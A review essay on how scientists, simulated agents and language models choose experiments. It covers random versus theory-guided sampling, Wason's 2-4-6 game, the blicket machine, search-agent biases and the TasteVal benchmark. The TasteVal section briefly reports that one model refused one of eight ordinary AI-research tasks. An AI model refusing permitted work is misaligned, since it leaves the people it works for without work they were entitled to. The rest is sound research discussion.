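Random choice was best or joint best whether a group had collected 50 observations or 300. In the other two sets of simulations, theory-guided agents did no better when observations were scarce, or when they already had good theories. Jessica Hullman discussed the preprint in a July 2022 blog post, *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, and Dubova replied in the comments. Dubova wrote that all three authors had expected falsification and crucial experiments to do best, but that after many further simulations they had found no context in which theory-guided agents did better.

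One could object that the model's falsifiers look near an earlier failure, whereas Popper's scientist would look wherever the theory is most likely to fail, including places nobody has tested. The learners are also very simple, and real phenomena are not bell-shaped clusters.

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues changed all of these things in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). Dubova was a co-author, so this is not a fully independent check. The true model was one of four established psychological models of how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name the colour of a printed word or switch between tasks. The learner fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting the probability of a response. It began with ten experiments and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. To falsify its theory, it trained a separate network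 to predict where the theory's errors would be largest, and it could choose any possible experiment.

| Strategy | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek novelty | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Test where the theory is least sure | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Test where two theories disagree | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Falsify | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The bolder kind of falsification won only on choices between gambles, where it reduced the error by about 2%. Testing where two theories disagreed raised the error by almost 40% on object sorting. On task switching, the error of both strategies grew as the data accumulated. The formula could reproduce the main effects of the four models but not match them exactly, so misspecification probably caused some of these increases in error.

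Musslick and colleagues attribute the success of random choice to more varied results, but their data fit this explanation poorly. When the learner tested where it was least sure, its results varied far less than under random choice, yet its theories were about as good in three cases out of four. The falsifier that won also had much less varied results than the random chooser. They report a correlation of 0.51 between variance and final error, but this means that more varied data went with larger errors. The correlation may arise because choices between gambles were both the most variable data and the hardest to predict. Still, it seems safe to say that random choice is a good default when little is known about the truth, and that a strategy guided by theory can occasionally beat it.

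The scoring also favors random choice, because it tests theories on a representative sample. A drug company looking for a rare but fatal reaction needs a theory that is right about a few unusual patients, and choosing experiments at random might include too few of them. The model also treats every experiment as equally expensive, but a physicist who can afford only one new detector in a decade can't choose its design at random.

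### Someone has to draw the boundary

Hullman's main worry was how to define the set from which a random sample is drawn. A researcher who wants to test randomly chosen chart designs must first decide which designs, tasks and data count, and that decision already reflects a theory of what matters. People are also bad at behaving randomly and may follow a hunch without noticing. An AI agent can avoid this second problem by using a random-number generator, but someone must still decide what to sample from. The tendency of Cang's models to choose whole numbers suggests that an agent that picks "random" values itself may do no better than a person.

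Dubova conceded that perfectly neutral experiments are probably impossible, but pointed out that perfect falsification may be impossible too. Hullman suggested a compromise in which researchers keep the theory but state the range of cases it covers and sample from that range. For example, some studies of overconfidence asked people whether Rome or New York lies further south. People tend to get this wrong because Rome is warmer but further north. Drawing pairs at random from all the world's large cities would show more accurately how often people are overconfident.

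A reader of the post recalled a similar problem in game theory. Researchers disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, a standard account of how rational players behave, predicts what people do. Each side chose games that suited its view and found what it expected, until someone proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games.

### Mapping the whole space of experiments

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) make a proposal related to Hullman's compromise, but far more ambitious, in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*. The title comes from a 1973 complaint by the psychologist Allen Newell. They argue that the social and behavioural sciences test one hypothesis at a time and never manage to put the answers together. For instance, a century of research on whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone has produced conflicting results. The experiments differed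 in their tasks, group sizes and incentives, and nobody recorded these differences in a way that allowed comparison.

Their alternative, integrative experiment design, has three steps:

1. List every feature in which experiments on the subject could differ. Each feature is a dimension, and each possible experiment is a point in the resulting space.
2. Run a sample of experiments from across the space.
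3. Build a theory that predicts the results, including those of experiments nobody has run yet, and test it on new points.

Almaatouq and colleagues describe some early examples. In one earlier experiment, researchers had reported that a cue people can't consciously see still influences whether they answer quickly or carefully. Baribault and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 small versions of that experiment, varying 16 features at random, and found the effect only when people could see the cue. Peterson and colleagues collected choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and found that people's well-known tendency to fear losses more than they value gains was stronger for some kinds of gambles than for others.

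The space of possible experiments can be enormous. Eight features that are each present or absent allow 256 experiments, and 30 allow more than a billion. Research on group performance might need over 50 features. Almaatouq and colleagues think random sampling soon becomes infeasible, and suggest using a model of the early results to choose later experiments. But choosing experiments this way would bring back the danger that random sampling avoids.

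The number of possible experiments may by itself be less of an obstacle than they fear. If an effect appears only when k particular features have the right values, a random experiment has a 1/2ᵏ chance of showing it, however many irrelevant features there are. With k = 3, the chance of missing the effect in 20 random experiments is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%, whether there are 256 possible experiments or a billion. With k = 10, 500 random experiments would still miss it 61% of the time. Random choice is therefore weak at finding effects that need a rare combination of conditions, and a good theory of where to look would help a great deal in those cases.

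In *Explore your experimental designs and theories before you exploit them!*, Dubova, Sloman and colleagues (2024) make what is probably the most important criticism of the proposal, that it commits a field to a list of dimensions too early. Researchers who study mental effort still disagree about which tasks require it, so a huge experiment on one task could hold them back. Early research on vision used artificial images. A thorough map of those images would have made the studies comparable, but researchers revised their theories because of cheap, separate experiments with natural scenes.

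In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues answer that the list of dimensions can change. If two experiments at the same point give different results, some dimension must be missing, and researchers should look for it. This works only if the missing feature varies between experiments. If every laboratory uses artificial images, experiments at the same point will agree, and researchers will see no sign that they should add natural ones. Almaatouq and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that testing one hypothesis at a time doesn't solve this problem either. They also welcome a suggestion that researchers with opposing theories should draw up the list together.

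Other critics doubt that a map amounts to an explanation. In a commentary published with the proposal, David Gal, Brian Sternthal and Bobby Calder discuss the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In its data, a preference for not intervening was concentrated in Western cultures. A later study with data from the same source used the classic trolley problem, in which one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In that study, the preference tended to be stronger in Eastern cultures. Gal and colleagues conclude that only a theory of why people prefer not to intervene can explain such results. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that they would judge a theory first by whether it predicts new results, even if it is too complicated to give anyone a feeling of understanding. The reversal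 is also a problem for that reply, because a pattern found in millions of decisions did not hold in a closely related problem.

### One adviser for everyone

In these simulations and proposals, researchers may share data, but each decides what to try next. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates a community whose members all consult the same AI system.

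Each agent's approach to research consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain tool, which gives about a million possible approaches (2²⁰). The value of each choice depends on five of the others. For example, a better microscope may be useless without a new way of staining cells. This is called an NK landscape, here with N = 20 choices and K = 5 links for each. Each place in the landscape is an approach, and its height is how well that approach works. An agent that changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements may get stuck on a low hill, where no single change helps even though better approaches exist elsewhere.

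The community has 100 agents. Without AI, an agent spends about a quarter of its turns looking at its neighbours' approaches and copies the best one if it beats its own. In the other turns, it tries changing one choice at random. O'Brien and colleagues added an AI adviser in two ways. In one version, agents sometimes consult it instead of their neighbours, as if asking for a summary of the literature. In the other, they sometimes consult it instead of exploring by themselves, as if asking it to analyse data.

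The shared adviser passes on four of the 20 choices made by one of the most successful agents, and the agent consulting it adopts them if they help. O'Brien and colleagues measured diversity as the average share of choices on which two agents differ. Diversity started at about one half and fell faster with the shared adviser than without AI, and faster still when agents consulted the adviser more often. When the adviser replaced the literature, the community improved quickly at first but settled on a worse approach in the long run. The community always did worst when the adviser replaced exploration.

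The simulations also tested a remedy, a personalised adviser that tries all 16 settings of the same four choices and recommends the best one for the particular agent. When agents consulted it at a quarter of their opportunities, diversity fell no faster than without AI, and the community did better than any other. When they consulted it at three-quarters of their opportunities, this community also got stuck. At that rate, a mixed community in which only half the agents had the personalised adviser did best. Its members with AI made large gains early on, while the others kept exploring.

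Lost diversity is only one reason for the poor results. Late in a run, the adviser seldom has anything useful to suggest, and an agent that asks anyway wastes a turn. In the version where AI use replaced exploration, frequent users explored in only about 19% of their turns, compared with 75% without AI. The version where it replaced the literature is better evidence that lost diversity does harm, since agents explored as often as before. The comparison between advisers is also uneven. The personalised adviser tests its suggestions for each agent, while the shared one only copies, so the personalised advice is better as well as more varied.

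### From simulated scientists to AI agents

A simulation can refute a general claim with one counterexample. Anyone who thinks that experiments guided by theory must teach us more than random ones now has to explain what is special about the real world, or about real scientists, that makes this true. We can't use the simulations to estimate how often or how badly real agents go wrong, because the results can change with details that nobody knows how to set. For example, when O'Brien and colleagues raised K from 5 to 10, frequent use of the personalised adviser became helpful.

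An agent built on a language model also differs from an autoencoder in ways that could matter a great deal. It starts with what it has learned from millions of texts, so its guesses about where to look may be far better. It can also change the form of its theory and check whether its data are too narrow, though it may not do so. A simulated landscape with 20 switches can't show whether real agents that share an adviser crowd together, so that has to be measured.

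The gap between perceived and actual success is easier to carry over from the simulations to a real agent, because an overseer can estimate it without knowing the truth. The overseer can draw some experiments at random from the space the agent is supposed to cover, have them run, and compare the theory's errors on these with its errors on the experiments the agent chose. If the errors on the random experiments are much larger, the agent has probably explained only the part of the world it chose to examine. The check uses some of the budget, and it can't reveal anything outside the space the overseer draws from.

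## Controlled experiments on how language models choose tests and searches

Researchers have to find out by experiment how a language model chooses its tests because, unlike the simulated scientists, it has no strategy written by a programmer. The researchers give the model a puzzle whose answer they know, record every test it runs, and change one feature of the puzzle at a time.

### Wason's players

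The oldest of these puzzles is Wason's hidden-rule game, which starts from the triple 2-4-6. According to a summary by Jhaveri and colleagues, 29 people played it in 1960. Six announced the right rule at the first attempt, and 21 eventually found it.

Wason calculated the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests that people made. It averaged 1.79 for the six people whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for everyone else, or about one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. Among people whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.50 for those who were right at the second attempt and 0.19 for those who were wrong again.

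The pattern is striking, but six people is a small group. The players also chose their own tests, so the figures can't show that incompatible tests caused the success. People who are good at puzzles may be more likely both to choose incompatible tests and to succeed.

### Language models in the same game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave the game to eleven language models, counting three Qwen models twice because they played both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long train of thought before it answers. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 89-67-2 fits "all three are prime", "at least one is prime", "all three are positive" and "no number is larger than the one before". The model states a guess, tests a triple and is told whether it fits the hidden rule, and repeats this for 45 tests. Each model played 80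 games, one for each of five starting triples for each of 16 hidden rules.

Without special advice, the success rate ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o solved nine games, all on its first guess, before running any tests, so none of its successes came from testing. Every model made more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with 0.14 to 0.72 incompatible tests for each compatible one.

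This scoring is generous because a game counts as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even one it later dropped. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Models that made relatively more incompatible tests tended to solve more games, as Wason's players did. But turning on the reasoning mode raised success and lowered the ratio:

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without | Ratio with |
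|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses or inferring more from each answer. The correlation also looks weaker within individual models. Of the six that used reasoning, four had a higher ratio in the games they solved than in those they failed, and two had a lower one.

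In a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of 12 candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. When they also encouraged tests incompatible with the model's current guess, the ratio for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.87 to 1.91, but it solved 76 of 96 games either way. The largest Qwen model also doubled its ratio, but its success rate rose only two percentage points, while the smallest model's rose nine. Whether tests are compatible with the current guess seems to matter less once a model has a list of the possible answers.

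### When a compatible test is the right one

Klayman and Ha's reply to Wason, that the useful kind of test depends on how the guess overlaps with the true rule, also explains why the ratio is an imperfect measure of bias. The rules from the game that starts with 89-67-2 cover all the cases that can arise:

| Guess | Hidden rule | Tests that can expose the error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are prime | At least one is prime | Only incompatible ones | 4-7-8 breaks the guess but gets a yes |
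| At least one is prime | All three are prime | Only compatible ones | 4-7-8 fits the guess but gets a no |
| All three are prime | No number is larger than the one before | Both | 2-3-5 fits the guess but gets a no; 9-8-6 breaks the guess but gets a yes |

The triple 4-7-8 is equally useful in the first two cases, but it counts as an attempt at falsification in one and as a sign of confirmation bias in the other. Since players don't know whether their guess is too broad or too narrow, it makes sense to run some tests of each kind.

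Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the measure by arguing that most of their hidden rules are broad. Some are very narrow, however. Only about one triple in 500 from the range they used consists entirely of primes, and triples of cubes are even rarer. For rules like these, a low ratio may reflect a good strategy.

### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have found ways to help people with Wason's game, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried two of them on the models. In one, Think-in-Opposites, the player picks one feature of an example and tests a triple that has the opposite feature. Suppose the starting triple is (12, −36, −36) and the player suspects that the last two numbers must be equal. The player would then test a triple whose last two numbers differ, such as (2, 4, 6). If that triple fits the rule, the last two numbers don't have to be equal.

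In Dual-Goal, the player has to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the original hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which are all the others. The experimenter answers "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The new labels add no information, but a triple that the player expects to break the DAX rule is now also one they expect to fit the MED rule, so even a player who prefers to confirm their guesses has a reason to test it.

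Across the six models that used reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 56% with these instructions. For models without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised average success by six points, and Dual-Goal lowered it by six.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of rule. With Dual-Goal, the reasoning models' success rate on rules about signs, such as "all three are positive", rose from 14% to 72%. On rules about special kinds of number, such as primes and cubes, it fell from 65% to 57%. Klayman and Ha's analysis may explain part of this difference, since the sign rules are broad and several of the others are narrow. But it can't explain all of it, because Think-in-Opposites, which also encourages incompatible tests, raised the success rate on both kinds of rule.

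Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to get models to choose tests this way without being instructed to. They collected 72,000 tests that models had chosen when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, and trained models to imitate those tests with the instruction removed. On rules that had not appeared in training, Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% after training on its own tests, and Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 59% after training on Qwen3-32B's tests.

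The new habit carried over to other tasks inconsistently. Each model in this comparison had learned from its own tests. In a puzzle about causes, the larger model's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, while the smaller one's hardly changed. In competition mathematics, where the models could retry after a wrong answer, the smaller model improved from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, while the larger one made no clear gain. If training had taught the models a general skill of questioning their own guesses, the gains would probably have been more consistent, although the larger model had less room to improve in mathematics.

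### The blicket machine

The puzzle about causes comes from research on child development. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the player has to find out which objects are blickets. One blicket is enough under an "any" rule, but an "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model could add or remove one object at a time for up to 32 steps, or stop early, and then had to say which objects were blickets. Models of several families and sizes did worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule, and worse with eight objects than with four.

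The "all" rule isn't inherently harder. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that always takes the step with the highest expected information gain, and it solved every game in about the same number of steps under either rule. Under the "any" rule, a player can put each object on the machine alone, and the machine lights up for exactly the blickets. The reverse works under the "all" rule. The player starts with every object on the machine and removes one at a time, putting each back before removing the next, and the machine goes dark for exactly the blickets. Someone who habitually tests objects alone will do well under the "any" rule but learn little under the "all" rule, where no single object lights the machine.

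GX-Chen and colleagues also gave every model the same ready-made records, including those from the ideal program, which contain all the information needed. The models' answers under the "all" rule improved, so their own poor tests had caused some of their mistakes. But all except DeepSeek's reasoning model still made a substantial number of mistakes, and GPT-4o still did worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. A model can evidently be good at drawing conclusions but bad at choosing tests. DeepSeek's model interpreted good evidence almost perfectly, yet when it chose its own steps, it sometimes eliminated fewer hypotheses than a program acting at random.

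Adults have the same preference for "any" rules, but young children don't. In one experiment, players first see evidence that a machine follows an "all" rule, and then see it used with three new objects. The machine stays dark with A alone and with B alone, but lights up with A and C together. Either C is enough by itself, or the machine needs both A and C. Placing C alone on the machine would settle the question, but the players only watch, and they are never shown that test. Four-year-olds tend to apply the rule they have just learned and conclude that A is a blicket too, whereas adults and most of the language models tend to conclude that it isn't. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models pick up the preference from text that adults wrote, which is plausible, but a similarity in behaviour isn't enough to establish it.

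Their remedy is to make the model consider more possibilities before it acts. The model repeatedly proposes hypotheses, and the procedure discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then chooses steps that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, discards those the results contradict, and continues. GPT-4o tested more efficiently and answered more accurately when it began with more hypotheses. With enough hypotheses, it did as well under the "all" rule as under the "any" rule. In Hintikka's terms, the procedure widens the range of attention. It works here because a game with eight objects has only 512 hypotheses, all easy to state. In a real research problem, the model might propose a hundred variations of one idea and still leave out the correct hypothesis.

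### Newer models and the same machine

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four objects, two of them blickets. Players had to identify both the blickets and the rule. The adults in the table chose their own tests, as the models did.

| Player | Solved under the "all" rule | Solved under the "any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
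| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The gap had nearly closed for GPT-5, which did better than the average adult, but was still wide for most of the others.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard game under both rules. The instructions may have helped, because they told the model that the rule was one of these two, so it had less need to come up with the "all" rule on its own. The instructions used by GX-Chen and colleagues had mentioned only "some hidden rule".

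Alderete and colleagues then made the game harder by changing the rule without warning. At first the machine needed two particular objects together, but once they had lit it three times, it needed a single different object. Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of its 14 failures, it had stopped at the third success, when the rule had just changed and there was not yet any evidence of the change. Sonnet solved 79 of the 81 games in which the machine lit up again after the change. When the new rule required three objects together, it solved 80% of such games. The 12 early stops are hard to call errors of reasoning, since almost nobody keeps testing a rule that has worked every time, but they show that an agent's conclusion can depend heavily on when it stops testing.

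Samiei and colleagues also studied what people gain by choosing their own tests. Each of 102 adults played the game while another adult watched the same tests and results. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the players identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers. The players presumably chose tests that answered the questions they had at the time. A person who reads an AI agent's log afterwards is in the watcher's position, and may find the evidence hard to interpret even when the log is complete.

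### Searching in invented worlds

Much of a research agent's work is searching documents, which involves choosing what to look up and what to read. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied these choices in ten models. They generated 1,000 small worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents about fictional people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The models could search for keywords, which returned up to three titles with short extracts, or open a document in full. Xiao and Yu knew which answer each document supported, so they could trace where a model had gone wrong.

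Each experiment kept the question and the documents the same and changed one thing about the agent's starting point: the order of the search results, a record of earlier work, or a hint from the user. Each comparison used about 200 worlds per model. The typical document was only 17 or 18 words long, far simpler than a scientific paper, so the effect sizes may be quite different in real research.

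One experiment tested whether the order of search results affects a model's answer. One of its questions asks who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. Three documents name the right person and two name someone else. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first instead of the one supporting the right answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate.

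When Xiao and Yu instead put the full text of all five relevant documents into the instructions, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This doesn't establish that searching makes agents prone to first impressions, because the agents that searched could use their tools only three times. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant documents had one source on each side and could not look further to find that the right answer had more support. An agent given all five documents could see that they favored the right answer three to two. Order may therefore have worked largely as a tie-breaker, and real search engines do tend to put better sources first.

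Declining to answer is a reasonable response to a tie, and some models often declined. GLM-5 did so in 89% of these trials, which helps explain why it showed the smallest effect. Claude Opus 5 declined in only 3%, and its wrong answers rose by 26 points. All of those wrong answers came from trials in which it hadn't opened the document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened that document, but it still answered wrongly in 66% of the trials in which it did.

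Another set of questions takes four steps to answer. To learn which organisation the curator of a fictional event founded, the agent has to look up the event, then the delegation that supplied the curator, then the curator's biography, and finally a founding record. A second trail, through the organising committee, does not lead to the answer. Xiao and Yu started some agents with a made-up record of ten steps along this second trail, some with an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and some with no record.

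With no record, every model turned to the productive trail in every world. The record of irrelevant searches affected only Qwen3-Next, which still found the productive trail 87% of the time. After the dead-end record, that rate was only 23.5%. Seven other models also changed direction less often after the dead-end record, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, while MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. Fable 5's safety filter rejected the made-up records. The two records were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. Something about the failed work itself kept the agents on the same trail, and this effect may also contribute to long research runs getting stuck.

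Xiao and Yu detected no difference in any model whether they described the same failed work as the agent's own or as notes from another assistant. This matters because people show a sunk-cost effect, persisting with something because of what they have already put into it, and one explanation is that they feel responsible for their earlier decisions. That explanation doesn't seem to fit these results. A simpler one is that a model tends to continue whatever pattern its context contains.

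In a more natural version, Xiao and Yu used the agent's own searches instead of a made-up record, and rigged the first five to favour the dead end. Most agents that searched a sixth time then found the productive trail, but many stopped before that. Qwen3-Next's main problem in this version was stopping too soon. It made a sixth search in only 12.5% of trials, but changed direction in 96% of those.

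### A wrong hint from the user

In the third experiment, the agent received a guess, called a seeded hypothesis, before it started to search. For example, a user asked who wrote a fictional set of tables, said they believed it was a particular person but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The user named the wrong person. Three documents supported each candidate, but those for the right author were firsthand records from the time, while those for the wrong one were later attributions, so a careful agent that found both kinds could work out the answer.

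The table compares trials with the wrong hint to trials with no hint. Counter-evidence means documents that support the right author. The first three numeric columns show falls in percentage points, so a negative number is a rise.

| Model | Accuracy | Trials in which a search returned counter-evidence | Trials in which the agent opened it | Wrong answers after opening it, with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
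| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

The hint did not detectably reduce the accuracy of the last three models. It reduced the accuracy of the other six by 15 to 44 points, but the agents lost the right answer at different stages of the search. Fable 5 is missing because of its empty responses.

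In most cases, the two GPT-5.6 models never came across the counter-evidence. Luna put the wrong candidate's name into 14% of its searches without the hint and 79% with it. A keyword search for a name returns documents that contain the name, and here those documents supported the wrong answer. When Luna did open counter-evidence, the hint made it no more likely to answer wrongly. Some of this effect may be specific to simple keyword search, since a tool that matched the meaning of the question might have returned evidence for both sides. But the behaviour resembles compatible testing in Wason's game, because the agent looked where its guess would be right and found confirmation.

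With the hint, Qwen3-Next still found counter-evidence in 66% of trials, only a little less often than without the hint. But it opened the counter-evidence in only 25.5% of trials, down from 58%.

With the hint, Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened the counter-evidence about as often as before, but then gave wrong answers anyway. GLM-5's rate of wrong answers after opening counter-evidence rose from 1% to 25%. MiniMax M2.5 opened it somewhat less often, but its larger problem was also how it answered afterwards, with its rate of wrong answers rising from 23% to 45%. For these models, a log of searches and opened documents would look almost the same with or without the hint.

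Experiments have also found that agents obtain evidence without using it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments on organisms to diagnose a fault that the researchers already knew. Of 6,596 experiments that the agents ran before committing to a diagnosis, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, compared with 19.2% for experiments chosen at random. This advantage was small, but the agents ran so many experiments that nearly every agent came across distinguishing evidence. They typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing it, so it hadn't come too late to use, but it barely influenced their conclusions. Choosing better experiments would have helped these agents little unless they had also used the results better.

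It isn't clear how much of the harm from the hint is confirmation bias. The agent might have favoured the name because it had become the working hypothesis, or because it trusted the user or wanted to agree with them. In another version, Xiao and Yu gave no hint and asked the agent to state its own hypothesis before it searched. That didn't measurably reduce any model's accuracy, which might suggest that deference to the user caused the harm. But the people in these worlds are fictional, so an agent has no basis for a guess before it searches and little reason to become attached to one. A scientist might be much more attached to their own hypothesis after months of work.

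### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to look for evidence against its own view. Xiao and Yu tried this with six of the models, all of which had received the wrong hint. One instruction was to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Another was to open at least one source for each candidate they had seen. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

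| Model | Accuracy, told to search for evidence against | Opening of counter-evidence, same instruction | Accuracy, told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 |

Sol's damage came from never finding opposing evidence, and the instruction to search for it repaired almost all of that damage. For Luna and Qwen3-Next, the same instruction repaired about two-thirds. The instruction to read both sides helped Qwen3-Next little, perhaps because an agent can't open a source for a candidate it hasn't seen, and its searches returned counter-evidence even less often under this instruction than before. Sonnet 4.6 had no damage to repair.

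GLM-5's result is more surprising. It was already opening the counter-evidence before the instruction, which hardly changed that, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points. Presumably it gave more weight to what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and did worse. Xiao and Yu don't explain why, but the design of the worlds suggests a possible reason. An agent that already favors the right author and follows an instruction to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis will look for documents that support the wrong author, and every world contains three of these. A model that weighs sources well can dismiss them as later and less reliable, but MiniMax M2.5 weighed sources poorly even without the instruction.

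Researchers who want to use such an instruction therefore need to know whether their agent never finds opposing evidence or finds it and misjudges it. In the first case the agent needs to search differently, and in the second it may need help weighing sources, or a second model to weigh them. MiniMax M2.5 became less accurate as it opened both sides more often, so checking only whether it had opened both would have shown an improvement. These were exploratory trials on selected models, and Xiao and Yu say that matching the remedy to the stage of failure is still a hypothesis.

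The trials also tested the instructions only on agents with a wrong hint, although right hints generally help. Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points when the user named the right author and fell by 43.5 points when the user named the wrong one. In these worlds, a user's hint therefore helps Luna on average if it is right more than about 59% of the time. An expert's hunch may well be that reliable, and these trials can't show whether telling an agent to argue against such a hunch would lower its accuracy overall.

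## Benchmarks of how well agents choose experiments and research questions

Invented puzzles let researchers trace a model's mistakes step by step, but they are far simpler than real research. Benchmarks use harder problems, often with no known best answer, and score an agent's performance. Recent results suggest that the best agents now choose experiments more efficiently than human experts when someone else has set the goal. The evidence about how well they choose questions is weaker, partly because people may not agree on what makes a question good.

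### Choosing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark measures only the last two. The benchmark consists of eight open-ended problems from AI research, kept secret so that no model can learn the solutions in training. Jaffe and Sherburn published one problem that is not in the benchmark. It gives the agent about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and the agent must select the 500 million that make the best training material for a small language model. The score depends on how well that model then predicts new text in each language.

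An agent might choose experiments well but score badly because it writes poor code, so Jaffe and Sherburn give the two jobs to different agents. The model under evaluation describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of computing time on a single high-end chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, with at least two on each task. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt.

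The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Suppose both use all 40 hours. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes at a score the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models in the study, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. Still, the test was demanding because it compared the model's average over six runs per task with the best of about three people. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

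How fast models are improving depends on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how long each run took to reach them. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear sign of acceleration.

Both trends can be right, because scores tend to rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose the expert's final score is 1 and each doubling of computing time adds 0.1. A model that needs half the expert's time to reach any score has a compute multiplier of 2, but it finishes at only 1.1. The faster trend helps estimate how much computing time agents could save, and the slower one how much better their results will be.

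The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had little protection against picking a variant that had scored well by chance. Such a pick couldn't inflate its final score, which came from data it never saw, but it could send the research in the wrong direction.

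More thinking between experiments may make an agent more efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, and it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Accurate predictions would save computing time by letting an agent skip experiments whose results it can already foresee, since it would learn little from them.

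### What came with the task

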